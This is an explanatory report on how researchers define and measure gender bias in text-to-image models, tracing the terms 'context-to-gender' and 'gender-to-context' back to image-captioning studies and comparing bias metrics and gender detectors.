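# Context-to-gender and gender-to-context bias in text-to-image generation

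## The two definitions and what a reader needs to follow them

Text-to-image models, such as Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 and GPT Image 1.5, are computer programs that produce pictures from a short written description called a prompt. Researchers who study gender bias in these models look at two effects. Suppose a user enters "a person playing an instrument" a hundred times. The prompt doesn't specify the musician's gender, yet eighty of the pictures may show men. If the user then enters "a woman playing an instrument" and "a man playing an instrument", the women may have different instruments from the men, even though neither prompt specifies an instrument. *Text-to-Image Generation for Art and Society* (Wu, 2025), a doctoral thesis from the University of Osaka, includes pictures that Stable Diffusion made from these three prompts, and the instrument changes with the gender word.

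In context-to-gender bias, the prompt specifies a context, such as an activity, a job or a place, and the model supplies a gender. In gender-to-context bias, the prompt specifies a gender and the model alters the context. "Context" means everything in a prompt or picture apart from the person's gender, including clothing, furniture and the layout of the scene.

### From prompt to picture

Much of the research concerns Stable Diffusion, because its code is open and researchers can examine how it works internally. It is a diffusion model, which means it learned in training to recover pictures from noise and makes a new picture by starting from noise alone. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2023) traces this process through its stages. A text encoder first converts the prompt into a text embedding, a set of numbers that represents its meaning. The program then generates random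 noise in a compressed space, where processing takes less computation than on full-size pictures. A neural network, guided by the text embedding, removes a little of the noise at each of a fixed number of steps. Finally, a decoder expands the result into pixels.

The guidance works through cross-attention. At each step the network computes, for every word and every region of the picture, a weight that measures how strongly the word influences the region. Researchers can turn these weights into a map for each word. In one prompt from Wu and colleagues, young women are having a picnic at a park in the daytime. A basket may appear in a region that the word "picnic" guides, though the prompt doesn't mention one. Grass may appear where no word has much influence, because it fits the rest of the scene. Such a short prompt leaves the women's clothes, the food and the trees mostly unspecified, so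 the model fills them in with what tended to go together in its training data. The gender word can affect these details even far from the person, because the encoder processes the prompt as a whole, and changing "man" to "woman" also changes the numbers for the words that come after it.

Later models work somewhat differently. Stable Diffusion 3, as Wu explains, passes text and picture through one shared attention block, so the picture in progress also affects the representation of the words. It also uses a straight path from noise to picture. If *x* is the compressed picture and *ε* the noise, the intermediate states in training are (1 − *t*)*x* + *tε*, and the network learns the direction *ε* − *x*, which it follows backwards from *t* = 1 to *t* = 0. Companies disclose much less about their commercial models. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) tests OpenAI's GPT Image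 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image as black boxes. The two definitions still apply to such models because they concern only prompts and finished pictures.

A random number generator produces the starting noise from a number called the random seed. Repeating a prompt with the same model, settings and seed gives the same picture, and changing the seed gives a new one. For a prompt such as "a person playing an instrument", a model therefore has some probability of drawing a woman and some probability of drawing a man, which researchers estimate by generating many pictures. Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026), in *ContextBias*, generated ten per prompt, varying only the seed, and pooled several prompts for each job. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, generated 200 per prompt. Larger samples give more reliable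 estimates. A model with even odds will produce seven or more men in ten pictures about one time in six, but will almost never produce 140 or more in 200.

Seeds can also be used to control for chance. Wu and colleagues used the same seed for the "person", "woman" and "man" versions of a prompt, so all three images started from identical noise and any differences between them came from the wording.

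### Kinds of prompt

A gender indicator is a word that states a person's gender, such as "woman" or "man". A neutral prompt describes a person without a gender indicator, and a gendered prompt contains one. A prompt triplet is a set of three prompts, one neutral, one feminine and one masculine, that are otherwise identical.

Many studies write their prompts from a template, for example "a photo of a" followed by a profession. Wu and colleagues wanted more natural sentences, so they took captions from four collections of image captions. They kept captions that contained "person" or "people" and no other word for a human, which ruled out a caption about a person and a boy playing badminton. They then replaced "person" or "people" with "woman" or "women" and with "man" or "men". For professions, they had ChatGPT write sentences, such as one about an ecologist in a lush green forest, and put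 "female" or "male" before the job title. This gave them about 73,000 triplets, each made up of a neutral sentence and its feminine and masculine versions.

Automatic swapping can produce faulty prompts. In one of Wu's examples, the neutral prompt describes "a small group of people" hiking through a forest, and the feminine version begins "a small women of people". The masculine version has the same fault, so comparing the two gendered pictures is still fair, but comparing either with the neutral picture is not, because the swap removed the word "group".

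"Neutral" describes only the wording of a prompt, and Balestrio shows that different neutral phrases can produce very different proportions of men. He generated 400 pictures per phrase from each of two models. With GPT Image 1.5, men made up 99.2 per cent of the pictures for "a human being", 63.7 per cent for "a person" and 27.5 per cent for "someone". A model's default, meaning what it usually draws when the prompt doesn't specify an attribute, therefore depends on the phrase used.

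*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of triplet, which combines a neutral prompt with one that agrees with a known stereotype and one that contradicts it. The stereotypes concern race, religion, age and other attributes as well as gender. When the stereotype is about gender, the prompt that agrees with it may be the feminine or the masculine one.

### Perceived gender

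To say that eighty of a hundred pictures show men, a person or a program has to sort the pictures. The people in generated pictures don't exist and have no gender identity, so they can only be sorted by appearance. In *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) point out that "gender" in these studies refers to perceived presentation and roles. Perceived gender is the gender that a viewer or a classifier assigns to the depicted person. Some studies use human raters. Others use a face classifier, ask a model that answers questions about pictures, or check whether the picture is closer to a text about a woman or a text about a man. Of the 36 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, six used categories beyond women and men.

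Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models*, reject the whole procedure. They argue that nobody should determine a person's gender from appearance alone, and that existing classifiers perform poorly for transgender people. They instead take the gender from the prompt, "a woman" or "a man", and count fifteen kinds of visible item in the pictures, including boots, ties and dresses.

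This works well for gender-to-context bias but does not help with context-to-gender bias, where the prompt does not specify gender and it has to be judged from the image. Any measurement of context-to-gender bias therefore inherits the errors and categories of the person or system that sorted the images, and Zhang and colleagues' objection applies fully.

### The wording of the definitions

*Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation*, a short survey by Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), defines both terms. Context-to-gender bias occurs when prompts without a gender word "do not result in equal probabilities of generating images of woman and man". Gender-to-context bias occurs when words that indicate gender "result in significant differences in the context of the generated image", such as differences in background or objects.

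A neutral prompt *n* is free of context-to-gender bias if P(woman | *n*) = P(man | *n*). This definition makes equality the standard, so researchers who prefer a different one, such as the share of women in a profession, are in effect disputing the definition. An imbalance in either direction counts as bias. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) reports that men appear in 76.4 per cent of 8,000 pictures of people in various occupations from four generations of Stable Diffusion, while Balestrio found women in 93.7 per cent of the pictures from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. The second result also shows that the name "context-to-gender" is a little too narrow, because a prompt like "a person, photorealistic" has hardly any context that could suggest a gender.

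The first definition does not specify whether the probabilities must be equal for each prompt or only across a set of prompts. They must be equal for each prompt if a model that draws every engineer as a man and every nurse as a woman is to count as biased, since such a model could still produce equal numbers of men and women overall. The definition also does not specify how to treat pictures that show no person, or several people of different genders. Girrbach and colleagues removed them, leaving about 2.3 million of roughly 3.2 million pictures. This is a reasonable choice, but their percentages describe only the remaining pictures.

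The second definition contains no target share, but it is unclear because "significant" can mean "large" or "unlikely to be due to chance". Wu and colleagues do not say in the survey which they intend. In their earlier study of Stable Diffusion they used the statistical sense, with the usual threshold of a p-value below 0.05. On that reading, whether a difference counts as bias depends partly on the number of pictures. If umbrellas appeared in 11 per cent of the pictures of women and 10 per cent of the pictures of men, the gap would be indistinguishable from chance with a hundred pictures of each, but highly significant with fifty thousand of each, which is about the size of the largest caption set in that study. A finding of gender-to-context bias is therefore not very informative about a model unless the size of the difference is also reported.

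The baseline for measuring these differences is also unclear. One can compare a model's pictures for "woman" with its pictures for "man", or compare either set with its pictures for "person". These comparisons can give different results. If the pictures for "person" already resemble those for "man", using "person" as the baseline will make it seem that only the word "woman" changes the pictures.

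Finally, the definition counts any significant difference as bias, whether or not it is harmful. This appears to be deliberate. In the Stable Diffusion study, Wu and colleagues remark that associating dresses with women may not be a problem while associating kitchens with women might be, and they set out to detect both. Zhang and colleagues measure much the same thing but call it a "difference" rather than a bias, because they do not assume that every attribute should be equally common among women and men.

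### Other names for the same things

The two names come from one research group in Osaka, so a reader who searches for them will miss most of the relevant work. Girrbach and colleagues study context-to-gender bias on a very large scale but call it gender bias. Dai and colleagues use the term "stereotyped defaults". The survey by Wan and colleagues sorts the literature by subject instead of direction. Its headings "default generation" and "occupational association" mostly cover context-to-gender bias, but "stereotypical objects" covers both directions. Some work under that heading examines whether a model gives ties to men and handbags to women, which is gender-to-context bias. Other work examines which gender a model draws when the prompt already mentions such an item, which is context-to-gender bias.

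Kolli and colleagues use "context" to mean only location and activity, which they contrast with a person's job. In this report, "context" also includes the job.

Usage varies even within the Osaka group. In their Stable Diffusion study, Wu and colleagues define gender bias as present if pictures from neutral prompts consistently resemble those from one kind of gendered prompt more than the other, or if particular objects appear more often with one gender. The first criterion compares whole pictures rather than counting women and men, while the second is close to gender-to-context bias. The terms "context-to-gender" and "gender-to-context" predate the group's work on image generation. *Model-Agnostic Gender Debiased Image Captioning* (Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia, 2023) applied them to models that write a sentence about a given picture.

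## From image captioning to image generation: where the definitions came from

Image captioning is the reverse of image generation, since a program takes a photograph and produces a sentence about it. Researchers were studying gender bias in captions several years before Stable Diffusion existed. They separated the two directions of bias because a fix that reduced a captioning model's mistakes about women and men also made it produce more details, such as a red dress, that suited the gender word better than the photograph.

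### Amplified associations

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, examined two programs that label photographs. One used imSitu, a collection of photographs, each labeled with an activity and the roles in it, such as the person cooking. The other used MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with five human-written captions each, and predicted which objects were present and whether the person was a woman or a man. MS-COCO has no gender labels, so Zhao and colleagues took the gender from the captions and dropped photographs whose captions mentioned both a man and a woman.

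For an activity or object *o* and a gender *g*, they defined a bias score:

*b*(*o*, *g*) = *c*(*o*, *g*) / [*c*(*o*, woman) + *c*(*o*, man)]

Here *c* counts how often the two occur together, and a score of 0.5 means no lean towards either gender. Women were 67 per cent of the people cooking in imSitu's training photographs and 84 per cent in the trained program's predictions. The difference, 0.17, is the bias amplification for cooking. Average amplification was 0.050 for activities and 0.036 for objects, and it was larger where the training data already leaned heavily. "Tuning", for example, had men in 88 per cent of the training cases, and the program predicted only men.

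Zhao and colleagues trace the amplification to the use of context, which usually helps recognition. A program that has identified cooking can use that to recognise a spatula that is hard to make out, and also to predict that the person is a woman. Their remedy adjusted the predictions for a whole test set at once to try to keep men's share for each activity or object within 0.05 of its training value. This reduced amplification by 40.5 per cent for activities and 47.5 per cent for objects.

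The bias score is still in use, and a survey by Wu and colleagues lists it among the measures for objects in generated pictures. But it counts only pairs of predictions, so it can't show what produced a pair. The program may have recognised cooking and then predicted too many women, or recognised women and then predicted too much cooking, and the score could be 0.84 in either case.

### Making the gender word depend on the person

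A captioning model can also pick up bias from the habits of the people who wrote its training captions, because each word it produces depends on the earlier words as well as on the photograph. In *Women also Snowboard*, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) wanted the words "woman" and "man" to depend on the person in the photograph and not on the surroundings. In one of their examples, an existing model produced the wrong gender for a person with a laptop, and a heat map showed that the laptop had influenced the word more than the person had. In another, the model produced the right gender, but the person had again had little influence on the word. Burns and colleagues count this as a failure too, because the model was not "right for the right reasons".

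Their model, Equalizer, adds two penalties to ordinary training. The Appearance Confusion Loss uses copies of the training photographs in which a patch of average colour covers the person. Wherever the human caption has a gender word, the penalty is the gap between the two probabilities:

| P(woman) − P(man) |

When the person is hidden, the model should give "woman" and "man" equal probability. The Confident Loss applies to photographs where the person is visible. If the human caption has "woman", the penalty is P(man) / P(woman), and if it has "man", the penalty is P(woman) / P(man). Because the penalty is a ratio, the model can still give a high probability to "person" when the evidence of gender is poor.

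Burns and colleagues measured the error rate, the share of captions with the wrong gender. Equalizer reduced it from 12.8 to 7.0 per cent on a test set with about three men to each woman, and from 19.3 to 8.1 per cent on a balanced one. The improvement came from photographs of women. On the first test set, the model without the penalties described women as men in 34 per cent of these photographs, compared with 13 per cent for Equalizer. For photographs of men, errors stayed between 4 and 5 per cent, but correct gender words fell from 75 to 59 per cent because Equalizer used more neutral words, which do not count as errors. Neutral words are sensible when the person is hard to see, but a model can also lower its error rate by using them more often.

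With Equalizer, the gender word still depended on the surroundings. When Burns and colleagues mapped how much each part of a photograph mattered for the word "man", the most important point was on the person in 51 per cent of cases, compared with 40 per cent without the penalties. When they covered the people in the test photographs, Equalizer's captions still mentioned men about twice as often as women.

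It also did nothing about the words that come after the gender word. Bhargava (2019), in *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models*, pointed out that most captions begin with their subject, so a model has usually generated "man" or "woman" before it describes the clothes and the activity. In one of Bhargava's examples from another captioning model, the word "man" led to "in a suit and tie". This master's thesis describes both directions of bias, though it doesn't use the later names. Its solution used one model to write captions without gender words and a separate classifier to judge gender from a crop that showed only the person. The program then put the gender word into the finished caption.

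Bhargava also found that the human captions contain guesses about gender. For a photograph of a motorcyclist whose gender nobody could tell, three of the five annotators described a man. For a similarly unclear snowboarder, two described a woman, two described a man and one wrote "snowboarder". When researchers calculate an error rate from such captions, they will sometimes count a model as correct for making the same guess as the annotators.

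### Two directions, two formulas

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, set out to separate what Zhao and colleagues had measured together. They call gender the attribute, *A*, and the thing to recognise, such as a keyboard, the task, *T*. A hat marks a model's prediction. Their measure rests on two differences:

Attribute to task: Δ = P(*T̂* | *A*) − P(*T* | *A*)

Task to attribute: Δ = P(*Â* | *T*) − P(*A* | *T*)

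The attribute-to-task formula measures, for example, whether the model finds keyboards more often than it should in photographs that actually show men. The task-to-attribute formula measures whether it finds men too often in photographs that actually contain a keyboard. Δ keeps its sign if the gender and the object occur together in the training data more often than expected by chance, that is, if P(*A*, *T*) > P(*A*)P(*T*). Otherwise its sign is reversed. The final figure is the average over all gender-object pairs.

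The comparison with chance corrects a second fault in the older measure. Men make up about 71 per cent of the people in MS-COCO but appear in only 56 per cent of the photographs with an oven, so ovens lean towards women. The older measure classed ovens as leaning towards men because men appear in more than half of those photographs. When the trained model associated ovens with women even more strongly, the older measure therefore recorded a reduction in bias.

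Keyboards were one of Zhao and colleagues' own examples of amplification. Men's share among keyboard photographs is 0.70 in the data and 0.83 in the predictions. Wang and Russakovsky took the same predictions and separated the directions. Among photographs of men, 0.32 per cent contained a keyboard and the model found one in only 0.20 per cent, so it was under-predicting keyboards. Among photographs that really contained a keyboard, it predicted a man in 78 per cent, against a true 70. The fault therefore lay in the gender predictor and not in the object detector. (The 0.83 is higher than 0.78 because it refers to the photographs in which the model predicted a keyboard, whether or not there was one.)

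The 70 per cent share may not reflect a stereotype about keyboards, since it is roughly what one would expect in a collection where 71 per cent of the people are men. The gender predictor also chose "man" too often in general, for 75.6 per cent of the photographs. When Wang and Russakovsky adjusted its threshold so that it predicted men at the true overall rate, the older measure of amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001, whereas the remedy of Zhao and colleagues had reduced it only to 0.021. Much of what had looked like many separate associations between men and objects was the predictor's general tendency to choose "man".

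To check that their formulas separate the two directions of bias, Wang and Russakovsky trained a model to predict gender and 66 types of objects from three versions of the photographs: the originals, copies with a noisy mask over the person, and copies with a full mask. Hiding the person should weaken gender's influence on the objects and strengthen the objects' influence on gender. They averaged the results over five training runs.

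| Measure | Original | Noisy mask | Full mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues' measure | 0.0101 | 0.0141 | 0.0193 |
| Attribute to task | 0.0009 | −0.0042 | −0.0051 |
| Task to attribute | 0.0267 | 0.0425 | 0.0491 |

The two directions diverged as expected, while the older measure rose, as if hiding the person had increased bias overall. A negative value means that the association is weaker in the predictions than in the data. For keyboards alone, task-to-attribute amplification rose from about 0.02 to 0.31 when a full mask hid the person. The confidence intervals for the two kinds of mask overlap, so only the difference between the original and the fully masked photographs is reliable. Wang and Russakovsky also warn against comparing the sizes of the two directions, so the table does not show that task-to-attribute amplification is the bigger problem.

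The formulas can miss bias when the data are balanced. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024) showed this in *DPA* by repeating the masking experiment on a set in which each of twelve objects appeared equally often with women and with men. As the masks grew, the model relied more and more on objects to predict gender, but the directional measure did not detect this because it depends on associations between labels, and a balanced set has none. The association may lie in something that nobody labelled. If most women in the cooking photographs wore hairnets and most men did not, a model could link hairnets, cooking and women even though the labels were even. *DPA* therefore measures how well a separate program can predict one label from the other, first with the true labels and then with the model's predictions. This method measures the two directions separately and also works on balanced data.

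Wang and Russakovsky used their distinction to criticise Equalizer. An ordinary model had captioned one photograph as a man selling bananas at a market. Equalizer correctly produced "woman", but put her in a red dress with an umbrella. For another photograph, with a baby elephant in the water, it produced a woman in a bikini next to a dog. In their terms, these captions showed less task-to-attribute bias but more attribute-to-task bias. A few captions can illustrate this problem but not establish how common it is.

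### What the rest of a caption reveals

In *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022) objected that the error rate covers only one word of a caption. They instead measured bias with LIC ("leakage for image captioning"), for which they hid the gender words in a set of captions and trained a classifier to predict from the remaining words whether the photograph showed a woman or a man. If women and men received the same kinds of description, the classifier could only guess, but a caption about somebody in a white dress with an umbrella gave it a strong clue.

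The score for a set of captions is the classifier's average confidence in the correct answer, with zero for every caption it gets wrong. A classifier without any clues is right half the time with a confidence of one half, which gives 0.25, or 25 on the scale that Hirota and colleagues use. They calculate one score for a model's captions and another for human captions of the same photographs, and subtract:

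LIC = LIC(model) − LIC(human)

People use a larger vocabulary than captioning models, which could distort the comparison. Before the human score is calculated, every word in the human captions that the model never uses is therefore replaced with a placeholder.

Human captions scored about 39, well above 25, so people also describe women and men differently. All nine captioning models scored higher than the human captions. The model that Equalizer builds on had an LIC of 7.2. Equalizer had the highest LIC of all, 11.8, although its error rate was lower (7.7 against 12.9 per cent). Hirota and colleagues suggest that training a model to get the gender right encourages it to use words that fit that gender, whether or not the photograph supports them.

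The same study also applied Wang and Russakovsky's two measures, and both were higher for Equalizer: gender-to-object amplification rose from 0.17 to 0.20, and object-to-gender amplification from 2.08 to 3.05. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that Equalizer simply exchanged one direction of bias for the other, which should have lowered object-to-gender amplification. Equalizer did produce fewer wrong gender words, but that is not the same as reducing object-to-gender amplification.

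LIC also has limits. Tokas and colleagues point out that leakage measures can't identify the direction of bias, since they show only that gender and the rest of the caption are associated. The source of the leakage is also hard to identify. When Hirota and colleagues covered the person and the object most strongly linked with gender, the LIC score for captions from one model, OSCAR, fell only from 48.5 to 39.0. They conclude that the language part of the model produces much of the bias. But the rest of the scene was still visible, and a kitchen can be recognised without its oven, so some of the remaining clues to gender may have come from the photograph.

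LIC and the error rate remain in use. *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (2024) applies both to captioning models whose training data include generated images.

### LIBRA and the two names

Hirota and colleagues named the two biases in 2023, when they also introduced LIBRA, a new method for reducing them. In captioning, context→gender bias means that a model uses the scene, or the words it has already produced, to predict a person's gender. Gender→context bias means that the person's gender makes certain other words more likely. According to Hirota and colleagues, Equalizer had reduced context→gender bias but worsened gender→context bias.

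LIBRA deals with both by learning to correct deliberately biased captions. To create context→gender bias in the human caption "A man leading a small child on top of a horse", the program hides the gender word and uses a classifier to predict it. If the prediction is wrong, the scene must lean towards the other gender, so the program swaps the gender word to match. In this example, the man becomes a woman. To create gender→context bias, the program keeps the gender word, hides 15 per cent of the other words and uses a language model, T5, to fill the gaps. It keeps the new caption only if the classifier now predicts the correct gender, with a probability at least 0.2 higher than before. In the example, the horse becomes a motorcycle. A combined procedure first changes other words with T5 and then swaps the gender.

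A second model was trained on about 115,000 such captions. It receives a photograph and a distorted caption, with a fifth of the words hidden so that it has to use the photograph, and learns to restore the original human-written caption. After training, it can edit the output of any captioning model without changing that model.

Hirota and colleagues compared LIBRA with Equalizer on the same underlying captioning model. The table shows their results beside the earlier ones. Lower scores are better in every row.

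| Measure | Source | No repair | Equalizer | LIBRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender errors (%) | Burns and colleagues | 12.8 | 7.0 | – |
| Gender errors (%) | Hirota and colleagues, 2022 | 12.9 | 7.7 | – |
| LIC | Hirota and colleagues, 2022 | 7.2 | 11.8 | – |
| Gender errors (%) | Hirota and colleagues, 2023 | 14.6 | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| LIC | Hirota and colleagues, 2023 | 1.4 | 6.8 | 0.4 |

The LIC figures from different studies are not directly comparable, because they depend on the language encoder inside the classifier. With a different encoder, the 2022 study obtained 1.8 and 7.3, which are close to the later values. The increase under Equalizer appears with every encoder the study tested, so it is probably real.

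LIBRA reduced LIC for all nine captioning models tested. It also reduced the error rate for seven of them, but the rate rose for the two that had the fewest errors initially, from 3.0 to 4.6 per cent for OSCAR and from 3.5 to 4.1 per cent for GRIT. One photograph suggests why. It shows a skateboarder too indistinctly for anyone to judge the gender, but the label is "male". OSCAR produced "man" and LIBRA changed it to "girl". More than 90 per cent of the skateboarders in the training captions are male, so a model that guesses from the skateboard will nearly always be right, which means that context→gender bias can lower the error rate.

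Hirota and colleagues use the error rate as evidence of context→gender bias, but they acknowledge in the supplement that it does not measure that bias directly, since a model may rely on context and still give the right answer. They call for a dedicated measure. This limitation weakens the claim that Equalizer and LIBRA reduced context→gender bias. Both reduced wrong gender words in most tests, and Burns and colleagues' maps show a somewhat greater role for the person, but the only measure in these studies that isolates the direction from object to gender got worse under Equalizer.

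### From captions to pictures

Wu and colleagues applied the two terms to image generation in their 2024 survey and said they had derived their definitions from the LIBRA paper. They kept the names, but image generation reverses the input and output. A captioning model finds the person and the context in a photograph, and the gender word is part of its output. An image generation model has to draw both the person and the context, and the gender word is either part of the input or missing.

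The biggest change is that there is no longer a right answer. A caption about a man is wrong if the photograph shows a woman on a snowboard. But the prompt "a person on a snowboard" doesn't specify a gender, so bias in the generated images can't be measured as an error rate. Wang and Russakovsky had already encountered this problem with programs that fill gaps in sentences. Many words could complete "The [blank] went on a walk", so the researcher has to choose which proportions count as unbiased, and a different choice can reverse a finding of amplification. Wu and colleagues chose equal probabilities.

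Equalizer's training had already included a similar rule. The Appearance Confusion Loss requires "woman" and "man" to be equally likely when the person in a photograph is hidden. A neutral prompt is much like such a photograph because it gives the scene without the evidence about gender. The survey does not make this connection, but the similarity helps explain why equality can seem the natural standard. When gender is unclear, a captioning model may produce "person", and Wang and Russakovsky suggest using that word throughout, which would remove task-to-attribute bias from captions. An image model can't avoid gender as easily, because viewers will usually see a woman or a man unless the figure is drawn from behind or far away.

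The comparison with training data also disappeared. Zhao and colleagues, Wang and Russakovsky, and the 2022 study by Hirota and colleagues all measured amplification, so a model that exactly reproduced the associations in its data would score zero. The survey's definition is stricter, because an image model trained on data in which 90 per cent of skateboarders were men would count as biased if 90 per cent of the skateboarders it generated were men.

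In gender-to-context bias, the prompt still gives part of the right answer, which is the person's gender. A model that draws a man for "a woman at a market" has failed to follow the prompt. But if it draws her in a red dress, the picture isn't false in the way that Equalizer's caption was, because there is no real woman whose clothes it could get wrong. The dress is evidence of bias only if red dresses appear more often for "woman" than for "man".

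The existing measures did not fit the new definitions neatly. The survey assigns "distribution metrics" to context-to-gender bias and "bias tendency metrics" to gender-to-context bias. But its distribution metrics include tests of whether objects differ between prompts for women and prompts for men, which measure gender-to-context bias. Its bias tendency metrics include the share of men that a model draws for neutral prompts, which measures context-to-gender bias. A study's prompts and what it counted are therefore a more reliable guide to which bias it measured than the name of its metric.

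Researchers can establish the direction of causation more firmly in image generation than in a collection of photographs. Wang and Russakovsky say in a footnote that their arrows show the direction of amplification and are not a claim about causes. Their caution is justified, because nobody can swap a woman for a man in existing photographs and leave everything else unchanged, and covering the person also hides clothes and posture. With a prompt triplet and a fixed seed, researchers can change only the gender word, so that word must cause any systematic difference, though this doesn't explain why training gave it that effect.

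The definition of context-to-gender bias compares the shares of men and women with an equal split, without such a swap. A researcher can turn this into an experiment by changing the context, for instance from "an engineer" to "a nurse". The change in men's share is then an effect of the job title.

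## Context-to-gender bias: who appears when the prompt names no gender

To measure context-to-gender bias, researchers estimate P(woman | *n*) and P(man | *n*) for a neutral prompt *n* by generating pictures with many random seeds and counting the perceived women and men. If *W* pictures show women and *M* show men, the estimated share of women is

*p* = *W* / (*W* + *M*)

and the share of men is 1 − *p*. Pictures in which nobody's gender is readable drop out of both counts. With 100 pictures and a share near one half, the 95 per cent margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. *Newer Is Not Fairer* covers 20 jobs and four versions of Stable Diffusion, with 100 pictures for each combination, and treats 16 of the 80 results as no more than indicative because they lie within that margin of an even split.

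### Measures of imbalance

Suppose a model draws 80 men and 20 women for one prompt. Researchers could report this in several ways.

| Measure | Calculation | 80 men, 20 women | Even shares | One gender only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of women | *p* | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 or 1 |
| Absolute deviation from equal shares | distance of *p* from 0.5 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Absolute gap | difference between *M* and *W*, divided by their sum | 0.60 | 0 | 1 |
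| Entropy, in bits | −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) | 0.72 | 1 | 0 |

Only the share of women shows which gender is in the majority. The gap is twice the deviation, so two studies can report different figures for the same pictures. *Newer Is Not Fairer* uses the deviation, while *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the gap.

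Entropy measures how uncertain the gender of the person in the next picture is. Kolli and colleagues use it to define a score called Bias Intensity, 1 − *H* / log *k*, where *H* is the entropy and *k* is the number of possible labels. With two labels, the invented result scores 0.28. If the classifier also had a "non-binary" label but never used it, *k* would be 3 and the same hundred pictures would score 0.54, so Bias Intensity scores are comparable only between studies that use the same set of labels.

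A mean absolute deviation averages the deviations of many prompts, ignoring their direction. Chance inflates it when samples are small, because deviations in opposite directions don't cancel out. A perfectly even model would still show a mean deviation of about 0.09 with 20 pictures per prompt, and about 0.03 with 200.

Researchers can also test whether a result is compatible with even odds. In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, Hammad and Sowah (2025) gave four models 30 job and activity prompts and generated 50 pictures per prompt with each model. The gender split differed significantly from even in more than 110 of the 120 cases. They also report that no model had even a 10 per cent chance of producing exactly 25 women and 25 men, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because a model with even odds would do so only 11 per cent of the time.

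### What an average can hide

If a model draws 80 men and 20 women for "an engineer", and the reverse for "a nurse", its average share of women is 0.50, but its mean absolute deviation from 0.50 is 0.30. Only the deviation reflects the imbalance within each prompt.

Such cancelling happens in practice. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, ran a hand-written set of job prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and got 53 per cent men. They attribute this near-balance to male-leaning and female-leaning jobs offsetting each other. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) reports that Ideogram, a commercial model, drew women in 153 of 291 pictures of people at work, or 52.6 per cent. But women made up 98 per cent of the pictures for jobs that are over 90 per cent female in Finland, and 8 per cent for jobs that are under 10 per cent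 female. *The Digital Mirror* counts this as fair because the shares follow Finnish labour statistics, but under the equal-probability definition Ideogram is strongly biased in both directions.

The average share of men can also fall without any improvement on a prompt-by-prompt measure. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, men's share fell from 77.0 per cent with Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 70.1 per cent with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, but the mean deviation rose slightly, from 28.9 to 29.1 percentage points. The newer model drew more women in jobs that women traditionally do, such as teaching, while 98 per cent of its pilots were men, compared with 80 to 88 per cent in the earlier versions.

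Pooling results from different models causes the same problem. Women make up 61.5 per cent of the people in Balestrio's 3,200 images, but the share is 93.7 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and 29.4 per cent for GPT Image 1.5.

### Reading gender from a picture

All these numbers depend on the person or program that classifies the pictures by gender. Face classifiers are usually trained on photographs of real people. Studies that instead compare each picture with texts describing a woman and a man mostly use CLIP, a program that scores how well a text fits a picture. Human labels are the usual standard for judging both methods, as well as a third automatic one, visual question answering. In *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?* (2022), three people judged each picture, with the option to answer "Can't judge", and the majority answer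 was used. The study's CLIP procedure also included a description for uncertain gender, and it first discarded pictures that fitted "a photo of an object" better than "a photo of a person".

Lyu and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of these methods. They took 100 prompts about professions, personalities, activities, objects and places, and generated 20 pictures per prompt with each of three models: Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0. Two people labelled all 6,000 pictures independently and then discussed their disagreements. About 64 per cent of the pictures showed men and 24 per cent women. The labellers couldn't assign a gender to the remaining 12 per cent or so, because the picture had no person, several people or no visible face. Lyu and colleagues then ran seven existing detectors and their own, CLIP-Enhance, on the same pictures.

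| Detector | Method | Clear pictures kept | Unclear pictures removed | Correct for men | Correct for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | text similarity | 100 | 0 | 97 | 90 |
| CLIP-Prob | CLIP, confident cases only | 19 | 98 | 100 | 94 |
| CLIP-Uncertain | CLIP with an "uncertain" option | 66 | 45 | 96 | 37 |
| BLIP-2 | question answering | 64 | 38 | 99 | 88 |
| Face++ | face classifier | 98 | 71 | 98 | 77 |
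| MiVOLO | gender classifier | 99 | 15 | 99 | 81 |
| FairFace | face classifier | 98 | 72 | 99 | 88 |
| CLIP-Enhance | face detection, then CLIP | 98 | 83 | 99 | 92 |

Every detector made more mistakes with women than with men, which inflates the count of men. At these error rates, FairFace would count about 45 women in a set of 50 women and 50 men, and Face++ would count about 40. These errors are large enough to make a balanced model look biased, but too small to produce the shares of 70 or 80 per cent men that many studies report.

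A detector can be accurate on the pictures it keeps and still give a poor estimate of bias. CLIP-Prob was nearly always right about the pictures it kept, but it discarded four fifths of the usable ones and overestimated Dreamlike's average gap by 27 per cent. This moved Dreamlike from the least biased of the three models to the second most biased. MiVOLO came within 3 per cent of the true average gap for every model because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, but it was less accurate than FairFace on single prompts. CLIP-Enhance had the smallest errors on single prompts, though its lead may be smaller on other pictures because Lyu and colleagues designed it after studying the other detectors' failures on these same 6,000.

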